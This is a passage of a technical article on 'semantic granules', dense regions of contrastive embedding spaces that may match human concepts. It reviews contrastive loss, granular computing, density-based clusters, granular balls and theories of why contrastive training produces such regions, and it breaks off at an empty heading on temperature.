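# Semantic granules: dense regions of contrastive embeddings that correspond to human concepts

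## Background: feature vectors, contrastive training and concepts

A semantic granule is a dense group of points in a neural network's internal space that corresponds to a human concept, such as dogs or complaints about late deliveries. Each point is a feature vector, a list of numbers that the network computes from an image, a sentence or a recording. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of the term, but many build search engines, recommendation systems and tools for inspecting neural networks on the assumption that inputs with similar meanings get nearby vectors. How far this assumption holds depends on how the network learned to compute its vectors. Many networks now in use learned through contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching inputs together and pushes the vectors of other inputs apart.

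### Encoders and feature vectors

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the input's feature vector (much of the literature says "embedding"). All of an encoder's feature vectors lie in its latent space. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, uses "latent space" for the output space of any layer of a network. One network can therefore have dozens of latent spaces, and it matters which one a researcher takes vectors from.

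*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google encoder that returns 768 numbers for each input. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger relative that returns 3,072. EmbeddingGemma 2 first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its 24 layers turn each token into a vector of 512 numbers that also depends on the surrounding tokens. The model averages these vectors, converts the average to 768 numbers with a linear map, and scales the result to length 1. Nobody decides in advance what each of the 768 numbers should represent.

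That last division normalises the vector to unit length. Suppose an encoder returned only two numbers, and gave (3, 4) for a photograph of a beagle, (8, 6) for a poodle and (4, −3) for a lorry. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the beagle's vector has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). The poodle's has length 10 and becomes (0.8, 0.6), and the lorry's has length 5 and becomes (0.8, −0.6). The cosine similarity of two normalised vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Beagle and poodle score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and beagle and lorry score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

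The poodle's vector was originally twice as long as the beagle's, but normalisation removes differences in length and keeps only direction. All normalised vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1, where the squared distance between two vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Vectors on the sphere are therefore closer together when their cosine similarity is higher. The beagle and poodle vectors are 0.28 apart, while the beagle and lorry vectors are 1.41 apart.

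### How contrastive training works

Contrastive training needs no class labels, only a rule for which inputs match. A simple example is SimCLR, an image method from Google introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020). SimCLR draws a batch of N images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two copies, called views, form a positive pair. The encoder computes a vector for each of the 2N views. For any one view, called the anchor, the other view of the same image is the positive, and the 2(N − 1) views of the other images are the negatives. A batch of 8,192 images gives each anchor 16,382 negatives, which nobody has to select by hand.

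A loss function then scores the result. The usual one is InfoNCE, which got its name from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For an anchor with vector z and a partner with vector z⁺ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the partner and all the negatives, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and works like the probability of picking the right partner out of a line-up; van den Oord and colleagues treat the loss as exactly that, a classification task with one right answer among N. It falls when the partner's similarity rises or when the negatives' similarities drop. The training program computes it for every anchor, changes the encoder's weights slightly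 in the direction that lowers the average, and moves on to the next batch.

The temperature τ controls how unevenly the push is distributed among the negatives. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) shows that each negative receives a share of the total push proportional to exp(sim/τ). For example, if two negatives have similarities of 0.7 and 0.1 to the anchor, the nearer one receives more than 99 per cent of the push at τ = 0.1 and about 77 per cent at τ = 0.5. As τ grows, the shares approach equality. A low temperature therefore concentrates the push on the anchor's closest neighbours, which are also the items most likely to resemble it in meaning.

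Temperature affects how the vectors are arranged. Wang and Liu trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the vectors were spread fairly evenly at a temperature of 0.07 but formed local clusters with space between them at 0.2. In *TeMo*, Duka, Schiele and colleagues (2026) describe coarse groups at high temperatures and per-item detail at low ones, at least when the encoder handles one kind of input. When images and text are used together, they write, temperature mainly affects the distance between the two kinds.

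An intermediate value of τ works best. Chen and colleagues froze their trained encoders and fitted a linear classifier to predict the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 59.7 per cent at τ = 0.05 to 64.4 at 0.1, then fell to 58.0 at 1. Doing better at the training task evidently does not always make the vectors more useful. Without normalisation, the encoder found the right partner more often (about 92 per cent of the time, against 88 in the run at τ = 0.1), but accuracy on ImageNet fell to 57 per cent.

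The contrastive loss has no term for concepts. In the idealised version in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), negatives are drawn at random from the data, independently of the anchor. One photograph of a beagle can therefore be a negative for another, and training then pushes the two apart. Engineers call such items false negatives, and *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes that they are likely in large batches and narrow subject areas. Shanbhogue and colleagues mask out negatives that duplicate the anchor or its partner, but this removes only exact copies, so other photographs of beagles remain as negatives. The loss alone does not explain why photographs of beagles still end up near each other.

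Human judgement enters contrastive training through the choice of positive pairs. Patches of one photograph tend to share their colours, so if cropping were the only alteration, an encoder could match two views by colour and ignore what they depict. Chen and colleagues suspected this shortcut and found that adding colour distortion gave much better vectors. They also apply the loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which they discard after training. The layer before the head scores more than ten percentage points higher on ImageNet than the head's output. In runs where rotation was among the alterations, a classifier could recover an image's rotation 67.6 per cent of the time from the retained layer and 25.6 per cent of the time from the head's output, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Two photographs that differ only in rotation may therefore be far apart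 in the retained layer but close together in the head's output.

OpenAI's CLIP pairs each image with a caption instead of an altered copy of itself. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each batch held 32,768 correct pairs, which gave over a billion incorrect pairings. The program averages the loss from image to caption and the loss from caption to image. It also adjusts the temperature during training, starting from 0.07. CLIP uses a linear map into the shared space and keeps it after training, instead of using a projection head that is later discarded.

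The pairs used in training affect which images count as similar. SimCLR pairs two cropped and recoloured versions of the same image, so similarity depends on the features that survive those changes. CLIP pairs each image with its caption, so similarity depends on what people write about pictures. CLIP also puts words and images in one space, so one can compare the vector of the word "dog" directly with the vectors of photographs.

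Sentence encoders are trained in much the same way, but a sentence is harder to alter than an image without changing its meaning. In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) left the text unchanged and passed each sentence through the network twice with dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the units each time, so that the two vectors differ slightly. These two vectors form the positive pair, and the other sentences in the batch are the negatives. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.825, compared with 0.759 when they deleted a word instead. The correlation rose to 0.862 in a version that used human-written pairs, where each sentence is paired with one it implies and a contradicting sentence serves as an especially hard negative.

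Both Google encoders of 2026 still use a loss of this form, now with text, images, audio and video in one space, but their training is not purely contrastive. EmbeddingGemma 2 starts from a pretrained language model, is trained in its first stage almost entirely to match the vectors of Gemini Embedding 2, and has an extra penalty that spreads random pairs out. Each of these may contribute to a dense region in such a space.

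### Why researchers look for concepts in latent space

A concept, in Schwalbe's sense, is a notion that people can express in ordinary language and attach to an input as a label, such as "person", "leg", "striped" or "rainy scene". Sometimes a single coordinate, or a single unit ("neuron") in one of the network's layers, corresponds to a concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length or negation.

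More often, a neuron has no single meaning. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports one neuron that responds to aeroplanes and airports, in both pictures and text, and another that responds to doughnuts and carrots. Researchers call the second kind polysemantic. The paper acknowledges that the distinction is not always clear, because "aeroplane" and "airport" can be counted as two concepts or as one (aviation). Contrastive encoders also seem to have polysemantic neurons. *CoE* (2025) measured more polysemanticity in CLIP's image encoder than in a similar network trained on ImageNet, although the test pictures came from ImageNet, which may have put CLIP at a disadvantage.

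A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network with more features than coordinates stores the features along overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks that contained both clean and polysemantic neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that polysemantic neurons also arise in networks with enough coordinates for all their features, that rotating the feature directions can create them, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Whatever the cause, reading one coordinate at a time is unlikely to be a good way to find concepts.

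Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already gone further in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They collected the images that scored highest on a single unit and those that scored highest along a random direction (a random mixture of units), and found that both sets looked equally coherent. They concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

If a random direction yields images that look related, then looking related is weak evidence that the network represents a concept.

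Researchers have since turned to larger units. Some look for directions in latent space along which the presence of a concept increases, while others look for groups of vectors that lie close together. Schwalbe's review describes an early example of the second approach, a 2019 method called ACE. It cuts images into patches, clusters the patches' vectors, and treats each cluster as a concept, represented by the cluster's centre. In cognitive science, Peter Gärdenfors had already modelled concepts as regions of a geometric space.

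Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) cite Gärdenfors in *SEMASIA*, a collection of feature vectors from 1,697 image models of many designs. In one model they examined closely, flower pictures from two separate datasets lay in the same region, and cats, dogs and bears separated along a few axes. They interpret the centres of such clusters as prototypes of concepts. Much of this evidence comes from maps that reduce 2,048 dimensions to a handful, which can create clusters that do not exist in the full space.

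Finding a real cluster of vectors does not settle whether it corresponds to a human concept. Vectors can lie close together because their inputs share a subject, but also because they share a background colour or a sentence length. The same cluster can cover a single breed or all animals, depending on the distance threshold. And because people can name almost any set of twenty sample images, being able to name a cluster is weak evidence that it matches a concept.

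## What counts as a granule

"Semantic granule" has no agreed definition, so anyone who uses the term has to define it by combining ideas from three fields. Granular computing covers how to form a group, statistics covers what makes a region dense, and research on explaining neural networks covers what qualifies as a concept.

### Granules in granular computing

Granular computing is a branch of computer science that works with groups of items instead of single ones. Its broadest definition of a granule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. In *Information granulation and its centrality in human and machine intelligence* (1997), he described granulation as dividing a real or mental object into clumps, and considered its fuzzy form central to human reasoning and concept formation. In *Granular Computing and Rough Set Theory* (2007), he defined a granule as "a clump of elements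 drawn together" by indistinguishability, equivalence, similarity, proximity or functionality. Intervals of numbers, bell curves and clusters of points are all granules in this sense. A granule can also be named with an ordinary word. For example, a temperature of 101.3 is a single value, while "high" is a named granule, which is already close to what a semantic granule should be.

This definition excludes very little. A hammer and a nail form a granule by function, although an image encoder may well place them far apart. A small example shows what stricter definitions leave out. Suppose an encoder maps each image to a two-dimensional vector of length 1, so an angle gives its position on a circle. Four photographs of dogs on grass lie at 10, 12, 14 and 19 degrees, and a sheep on grass lies at 17. Four cars lie at 100, 103, 105 and 108 degrees. The other three images are a dog on a sofa at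 55, a bicycle at 150 and a bowl of soup at 230. Most people would see one group near 14 degrees and another near 104, but it is less obvious whether the first is a group of dogs, because it includes the sheep.

Rough set theory, which the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak developed, starts from descriptions instead of distances. Pawlak, in *Granularity of Knowledge, Indiscernibility and Rough Sets*, puts two objects in the same granule when they have identical values on every recorded attribute. Suppose someone records only the surface under each subject: grass, sofa, road or table. The five images on grass then form one granule, because nothing in the record separates the sheep from the dogs, and the dog on the sofa is a granule by itself. No combination of these granules gives exactly the dogs, so Pawlak brackets the concept between two sets. The lower approximation consists of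 the granules that lie wholly inside the concept, here only the dog on the sofa. The upper approximation consists of every granule that overlaps the concept, here all six animals. Each image also gets a degree of membership in the concept,

$$\mu(x) = \frac{|B(x) \cap X|}{|B(x)|}$$

where B(x) is the granule that contains image x, X is the concept, and the bars count members. For every image on grass, including the sheep, membership in "dog" is 4/5. If the record also noted which animals have wool, the sheep would form its own granule and the dogs would be an exact union of granules.

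Feature vectors are almost never identical, so in a latent space this rule would put nearly every image in its own granule. Pawlak mentions a looser rule that only requires objects to be similar enough, but it produces granules without sharp edges. If images up to 5 degrees apart count as indistinguishable, the dog at 14 matches the dogs at 10 and 19, but those two do not match each other.

How large should a granule be? Witold Pedrycz's principle of justifiable granularity treats this as a trade-off between coverage, the share of the data that a granule contains, and specificity, which falls as the granule grows. For an interval A and N data points, Pedrycz (2015), in *Concepts and Design Aspects of Granular Models of Type-1 and Type-2*, gives

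$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \frac{\text{number of points in } A}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{sp}(A) = \exp(-\mathrm{length}(A))$$

and, as an alternative specificity, 1 minus the interval's length divided by the range of the data. The best granule is the one with the largest product cov(A) · sp(A).

Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *Measures of Specificity Used in the Principle of Justifiable Granularity*, derive the product from decision theory. Replacing data points with a granule of size ε loses more information as ε grows, so its utility u(ε) falls. The granule contains a share P(ε) of the points, and the analyst discards the rest at a fixed utility u₀. The expected utility is P(ε)u(ε) + (1 − P(ε))u₀, or P(ε)(u(ε) − u₀) + u₀. Since the final u₀ is constant, the best size maximises coverage, P(ε), times specificity, u(ε) − u₀. They explain the exponential by requiring that the best granule stay the best if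 an overlooked measurement error forces every granule to grow by the same amount. The utility must then be either exponential or linear in ε.

The two forms can select very different granules. If we cut the circle at 0 degrees and treat it as a line, the exponential form with lengths in radians gives the highest score to the interval from 10 to 19 degrees, at 5/12 × 0.85 = 0.36. With lengths in degrees, the specificity of that interval drops to exp(−9), about 0.0001, and a single image scores highest. The linear form gives the highest score to the whole stretch from 10 to 108 degrees, dogs and cars together, at 10/12 × 0.55 = 0.46. The principle therefore still requires choosing a scale, and Pedrycz himself writes that no level of granularity is universal. It also does not account for meaning, since specificity measures only how narrow a granule is.

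Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi (2022), in *Concept-wise granular computing for explainable artificial intelligence*, applied the idea to neural networks. They describe a recent interest in "the emergence of these semantically relevant information granules in the latent space", the nearest precedent for the term "semantic granule". They doubt that such granules form without help. Ordinary training does not ensure that a network places each concept in one easily separated part of its latent space, although many methods assume this placement. Information about a concept may instead be scattered across the whole network. Their own system, built for factory data, uses concept labels during training to arrange the latent space.

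### Regions of high density

The statistician John Hartigan proposed a definition that needs no labels and no particular shape. Hartigan (1981), in *Consistency of Single Linkage for High-Density Clusters*, defines clusters as the maximal connected sets of the form

$$\{x : f(x) \ge c\}$$

where f(x) is the density of the population at point x and c is a chosen level. "Connected" means that the set is in one piece, and "maximal" means that no larger connected set at the same level contains it. Raising c shrinks the clusters or breaks them up, while lowering it makes them grow and merge. The clusters at all levels form a tree, in which any two are either nested or disjoint.

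For the twelve images a crude estimate of density will do. Hartigan considers one in which the density at a point depends only on the distance to the nearest data point. Two neighbouring images then belong to the same cluster when the gap between them is small enough, and a lower density level allows a wider gap. Leaving aside single images and the fragments that exist below 3 degrees, the tree has these groups before everything merges at 80 degrees:

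| Position | Forms at a gap of | Merges at a gap of | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19° | 3° | 36° | four dogs, one sheep |
| 100–108° | 3° | 42° | four cars |
| 10–55° | 36° | 45° | five dogs, one sheep |
| 100–150° | 42° | 45° | four cars, one bicycle |
| 10–150° | 45° | 80° | everything except the soup |

As the level falls, the images on grass become part of a group of animals and the cars part of a group of vehicles. The five dogs do not form a cluster of their own at any level, because the sheep lies between two of them.

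The definition leaves the choice of level to the analyst, and the number of clusters can depend on that choice. *Moving Up the Cluster Tree with the Gradient Flow* (2021) gives an example of a density with two peaks. It has one cluster at any level up to about 0.035 and two from there up to about 0.279, where the lower peak disappears. The clusters at a given level also do not cover the whole population, since points in sparse areas belong to none of them.

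Arias-Castro and Coda (2024) point out in *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* that statisticians have no generally accepted definition of a cluster in a population. One approach counts each bell curve in a fitted mixture as a cluster, but a mixture with a single peak can then contain several clusters. Arias-Castro and Coda argue for Hartigan's tree from three axioms, which they first state for densities that are constant on patches. A cluster must be connected, must not cut through a patch of constant density, and must have a density that everywhere exceeds that of the neighbouring patches outside it. The finest hierarchy that satisfies the axioms, once extended to continuous densities, is Hartigan's tree under mild conditions. K-means, the popular algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, can violate all three axioms.

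Under this definition, a region can be elongated or curved, and two members of a cluster can be further from each other than one of them is from an outsider. A series of photographs that changes gradually from huskies to wolves could form one long cluster if no sparse stretch interrupts it, even though the animals at its ends differ. The definition leaves out rare items such as the dog on the sofa, which is as much a dog as the others but has no close neighbours. Adding fifty more pictures of dogs on sofas could create a dense region around 55 degrees without any change to the encoder, so whether a region is dense depends on both the encoder and the dataset.

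### Granular balls

A much simpler shape is the granular ball, which *Granular-Ball Computing* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines as all points within a distance r of a centre c. The centre is the mean of the members, and the radius is either their average or their maximum distance from the centre. Xia and colleagues prefer balls because a centre and a radius describe one in any number of dimensions, and they reserve ellipsoids and rectangles for low-dimensional data.

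A ball must also pass a quality threshold. With labelled data, the usual measure is purity, the share of members that carry the ball's most common label. *Generation of Granular-Balls for Clustering Based on the Principle of Justifiable Granularity* (Jia, Zhang and Pedrycz, 2024) gives 0.99 as an example threshold. The ball around the five images on grass has its centre at 14.4 degrees and a maximum radius of 4.6. At that threshold it fails if the labels name the subject, which gives a purity of 0.8, but passes if they name the surface, which gives a purity of 1. The four cars form a ball with its centre at 104 degrees and a radius of 4, which passes under either labelling. Purity is Pawlak's degree of membership computed for the most common label, and like his granules it depends on what someone chose to record.

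For data without labels, Jia and colleagues turn to coverage and specificity. They score a ball by

$$D = n \cdot \exp(-\gamma R)$$

where R is the average radius, n is the number of members within that radius, and γ, which is zero or positive, sets the penalty for size. The ball around the images on grass has R = 2.88 and n = 3, because the two outermost dogs lie beyond the average radius even though they count as members. Including the dog on the sofa gives R = 11.28 and n = 5. At γ = 0.05 the larger ball scores higher, 2.85 against 2.60, and at γ = 0.1 the smaller one does, 2.25 against 1.62. Changing γ therefore does much the same job as changing the density level.

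Balls fit elongated regions poorly. In two dimensions, a ball that encloses a strip ten units long and one unit wide has a radius of about five, and the strip fills only about an eighth of the ball. Covering the strip with a row of small balls instead splits one dense region into several granules. A ball can also pass a purity test without being dense. If a set of car photographs forms two tight clumps with nothing between them, a ball that encloses both clumps has a purity of 1 and an empty centre.

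### Semantic fields

*One Swallow Does Not Make a Summer* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) also starts from a centre and a radius, but adds a description of the directions in which the members spread. It defines a semantic field as a set of vectors with a central member from which every other member is less than ε away, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. With ε = 0.01, or about 8 degrees, the dog at 14 is the centre of a field that contains all five images on grass.

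The definition does not require a field to be dense, so two images alone can form one. Read literally, it also does not require a field to include everything within the radius, so the four dogs on grass could be a field without the sheep. Elsewhere, Sun and colleagues treat a field as the whole neighbourhood of its centre. This reading seems more sensible, because if members could be picked by hand, a field could be made to match almost any concept.

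They then represent each field by its span, the set of all weighted sums of its members, which they call the field's subspace. They do this to discount near-duplicates. "Coke" adds almost no new direction to a field that already contains "Coca-Cola", whereas "Sprite" and "Pepsi" do. But real vectors are rarely exact multiples of one another, and any two vectors on the circle span the whole plane unless they are identical or opposite. Similarly, 768 independent vectors span the whole of a 768-dimensional space. In large fields, the useful information is therefore in the singular values, which measure how strongly the members extend along each direction.

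Singular values also determine where a field ends. The algorithm of Sun and colleagues repeatedly merges the two nearest clusters and computes what they call the semantic shift,

$$\Delta F = \sum_i |\sigma_i - \tilde{\sigma}_i| \cdot d(v_i, \tilde{v}_i^{*})$$

where σᵢ and σ̃ᵢ are the singular values before and after the merger, and d is the distance between an old direction and its nearest new counterpart. A shift more than three standard deviations above the recent average marks the start of a new, more abstract field. In their small demonstration, this happens when "Apple" joins a cluster of MacBook names.

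The radius rules out regions that extend too far from the centre. Within that limit, the singular values show whether a region is long or round, which a ball does not. The subspace cannot serve as the region's boundary because it extends without end, passes through the origin, and contains the exact opposite of every member.

The evidence that semantic fields match human concepts is modest. Sun and colleagues used their subspaces as a classifier and reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 48.5 per cent on text and 60.5 per cent on images. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, reached 47.6 and 62.1 per cent. They also compared their clusters with four-level hierarchies of labels, but a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote those hierarchies. The formula they print for the comparison scores each label by the largest share of its items that fall in a single cluster,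 so one cluster containing the entire dataset would get a perfect score.

### When a region is also a concept

None of these definitions establishes what people would recognise as a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues, who introduced the patch-clustering method ACE in 2019, required a concept to be meaningful, coherent and important. A concept is meaningful if an example makes sense on its own and different people would give it a similar meaning. It is coherent if its examples resemble one another and differ from examples of other concepts. It is important if the network needs it to predict a class correctly.

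The importance requirement is hard to apply to contrastive encoders. Ghorbani and colleagues were explaining classifiers, whereas a contrastive encoder returns a vector and predicts no class. One could fit a classifier to the vectors and test which regions it depends on, but the result would change with the classifier's task. It is better to ask separately whether a region matches a concept and whether some later system uses that region.

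Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts correspond to convex regions, meaning that anything lying between two members is also a member. If two shades are red, every shade between them should be red too. Convexity would help explain how people learn a concept from a few examples, since the examples determine much of the region. It also fits the idea of prototypes, because assigning every point in ordinary flat space to its nearest prototype produces convex regions.

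The proposal applies to spaces whose dimensions, such as hue and brightness, reflect how people perceive similarity, and an encoder's latent space may not be one of them. On the example circle, the arc between the dogs at 14 and 19 degrees contains the sheep at 17, so "dog" is not a convex region there. Granular balls are always convex in flat space, while a dense region in Hartigan's sense can be a crescent or a ring. Defining semantic granules as convex would rule out such shapes in advance, even though researchers can test whether concepts form them.

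### A working definition

For a given encoder, layer, dataset, distance measure and scale, a semantic granule can be defined as a connected region of latent space that meets five conditions:

1. Density: the estimated density of feature vectors exceeds a stated level throughout the region.
2. Boundary: density falls off around the region, and a stated rule determines whether a new vector lies inside.
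3. Stability: the region keeps most of its members under moderate changes in scale or a fresh sample of the data.
4. Commonality: the members share some property more often than the rest of the data does.
5. Recognisability: people who did not help to choose the property can identify it and apply it to new cases.

Density, boundary and stability are geometric, so a researcher can check them without looking at the images. To check commonality, the researcher also needs labels or descriptions, and recognisability has to be tested with people. A region can fail any one of these tests and pass others. Thousands of copies of one corrupted file would form a dense, stable region, and the copies would have plenty in common, but people might be unable to name what they share. The five dogs in the example are easy to recognise as dogs, but they do not form a region.

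The four car images meet the geometric conditions. They remain a separate group for any permitted gap from 3 to 42 degrees, and none of the other eight images shows a car. The wider groups, animals and vehicles, have equally clear names, but the animal group exists only for gaps between 36 and 45 degrees and the vehicle group only for gaps between 42 and 45. With so few images, this is weak evidence that the wider groups are stable. The dog on the sofa, the bicycle and the soup are single points, so they are not granules on their own.

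The five images on grass also form a region that is dense, separate and stable. "Dog" (four of five inside, one of seven outside), "animal" (five of five, one of seven) and "on grass" (five of five, none of seven) all pass the commonality test, so that test does not determine which concept the region corresponds to. "On grass" and "animal on grass" both separate the members from the other images perfectly. New images would help to choose between the names. A photograph of an empty lawn at 15 degrees would favour "grass", while a photograph of a dog on a beach at the same position would count against it.

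## Why contrastive training produces dense regions

At first sight, contrastive training ought to prevent dense regions. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that the contrastive loss rewards two properties. Alignment means that the two members of a positive pair have nearby vectors. Uniformity means that the vectors as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. They measure the two with

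$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{positive}}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{a}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y\ \text{independent}}\; e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{2}}$$

where f(x) is the normalised vector of input x, 𝔼 is an average over pairs, and a and t are positive constants. Lower is better for both. In the second measure, two vectors at the same point contribute 1 to the average and two distant vectors contribute much less, so the value is low when few pairs are close. Wang and Isola proved that only a perfectly even spread minimises it. They also proved that, as the number of negatives grows without limit, the contrastive loss approaches a sum of two terms (apart from a constant that grows with that number). Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and perfect uniformity minimises the second if any encoder can achieve it.

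An even spread has the same density everywhere. In Hartigan's terms, the whole sphere is one cluster at every level up to that density, and there are no clusters above it. An encoder that achieved a perfectly even spread would have no semantic granules.

### Why a low loss is not enough

Wang and Isola point out that no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform on views of a finite set of images. Perfect alignment puts every view of an image at one point, so N images occupy at most N points, and the embeddings are not uniform because the rest of the sphere is empty. The resulting dense spots are of little use because each may hold only the views of a single image.

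The loss does not determine which photographs become neighbours either. Wang and Liu observe that it stays the same if two images swap places along with their views. If the twelve images from the earlier example (six animals, four cars, a bicycle and a bowl of soup) are spaced every 30 degrees around the circle, with all the views of an image at one point, the loss is the same whether the animals are side by side or alternate with the other things.

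*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives a general counterexample based on this weakness. Each image is placed at a random point on the sphere, and all its views share that point. With enough images, the contrastive loss is at its minimum, yet a classifier for K equally common classes is barely more accurate than guessing, which is right 1/K of the time. Something besides a low loss must therefore bring photographs of dogs together.

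### Overlapping views

Zhang, Wang and Wang's explanation, first given in *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022), is that different images can produce the same view. Tight crops of two different cars, for example, may each show only a tyre. Training pulls the tyre towards the other views of both cars, so the two cars move together although the program never pairs them.

Images can be treated as points in a graph, with a link between any two that share a view. Suppose training has brought every positive pair to within a distance ε. Two cars with a shared view are then at most 2ε apart, because each is within ε of that view, and every further link in a chain of cars adds at most another 2ε. A whole class can therefore gather in a small region if short chains connect its members, even if most of them share no view directly.

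The resulting guarantee is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

The left side is the loss of a classifier that compares each vector with the class averages, and the first term on the right is the contrastive loss, both rescaled to make them comparable. D is the largest radius of any class's graph, counted in links. α bounds the probability that the two views in a positive pair have different labels, and M is the number of negatives. Stronger alterations shorten the chains and reduce D, but alterations that are too strong also produce views that could come from any class, which raises α.

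The theory therefore predicts that accuracy should first rise and then fall as the alterations get stronger. Zhang, Wang and Wang tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying the size of the random crops. A linear classifier reached 25 per cent accuracy when each crop kept at least 99 per cent of the image, 75 per cent with crops of 8 to 100 per cent, and 29 per cent with crops of 1 to 3 per cent. They could not search every possible crop for identical views, so they linked two images in the graph whenever a pretrained encoder gave some of their views nearly the same vector. With crops of 8 to 100 per cent, 96.4 per cent of the links joined images of the same class, while with crops of 1 to 3 per cent, 87.6 per cent joined images of different classes.

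### The spectral account

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, use a graph whose points are the views themselves. The weight of the link between two views is the probability that a randomly drawn image produces both. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have a weight of practically zero. They train on a variant of the contrastive loss,

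$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^{\top}f(x^{-}))^{2}\big]$$

where x⁺ is another view of the same image, x⁻ is a view of an independently drawn image, and vectors may have any length. HaoChen and colleagues proved that minimising this loss amounts to spectral clustering, an older technique that uses the main eigenvectors of a graph's link matrix to cut the graph where it has few links.

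Suppose the views form two equally large groups, no image produces views in both, and each view is equally likely to be paired with any other in its group. If the encoder puts all views at one point, the best vector length is 1 and the loss is −2 + 1 = −1. Putting the groups at opposite points also gives −1, because the second term squares the product, which removes its sign. If the groups are at right angles and the vectors have length √2, the first term is −4. The second is 4 for half the pairs and 0 for the rest, so it averages 2. The loss is then −2, the lowest possible value, so minimizing it puts each group at its own point.

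On this account, a latent space should have one region for every well-connected part of the graph, whether or not people have a word for it. HaoChen and colleagues expect dog breeds to form separate parts, which a classifier can later combine into "dog". Their main theorem limits the error of a linear classifier to roughly α/ρ², where α is the error of the best guess at an image's class from one view, and ρ is large when every way of splitting the graph into more parts cuts many links. The vectors need more than twice as many coordinates as the graph has parts.

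The graph covers every image that could occur, including those outside the training set. Images of two very different French bulldogs may be connected only through a series of intermediate images that nobody has taken. HaoChen and colleagues acknowledge that a graph of the training images alone would have almost no links, so their account depends on the network generalising from the images it has seen to the ones in between.

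### What the architecture contributes

In CIFAR-10, views of different images rarely overlap, even when the images belong to the same class. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, trained a network to identify which of 5,000 images of the same class a view came from. The network was right on more than 99.5 per cent of new views, which would be impossible if different images often produced the same view.

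Saunshi and colleagues also proved that if views never overlap, then under mild conditions, shuffling the positions that any encoder assigns to images gives another encoder whose loss is no higher but whose classification accuracy is close to chance. In that case, a theory that considers only the views and the loss value cannot guarantee good classification. Since contrastive training does work, they attribute part of its success to inductive bias, the tendency of a particular architecture and training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others.

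Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment that added a few pseudo-random "hash pixels" to each image so that views of different images could never coincide. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss than a convolutional network (ResNet-18), but their vectors were nearly useless for classification because the two models had learned to match views by the added pixels. The ResNet ignored those pixels and classified about as well as before. In a simpler artificial task, a linear encoder had a higher loss than a two-layer network (5.134 against 5.039) but a much higher accuracy (99.5 per cent against 74.1).

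The objection weakens the theory of overlapping training images more than the spectral account. Telling 5,000 photographs apart is easier than telling apart all possible photographs, and HaoChen and colleagues never claimed that the training images share views. But if the training set contains almost no links, the network's inductive bias has to supply them by giving similar vectors to similar views. Zhang, Wang and Wang's test also depends on this bias, since they counted views as overlapping when an encoder placed them close together.

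All three architectures in Saunshi and colleagues' study behaved much alike with the full set of SimCLR alterations, but diverged when the alterations were weaker, for example without random cropping. The architecture seems to matter less when the alterations are strong. The hash-pixel experiment contradicts a theory of overlap alone, which would predict the same regions from any architecture trained to the same loss on the same views.

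### Temperature and the choice of pairs

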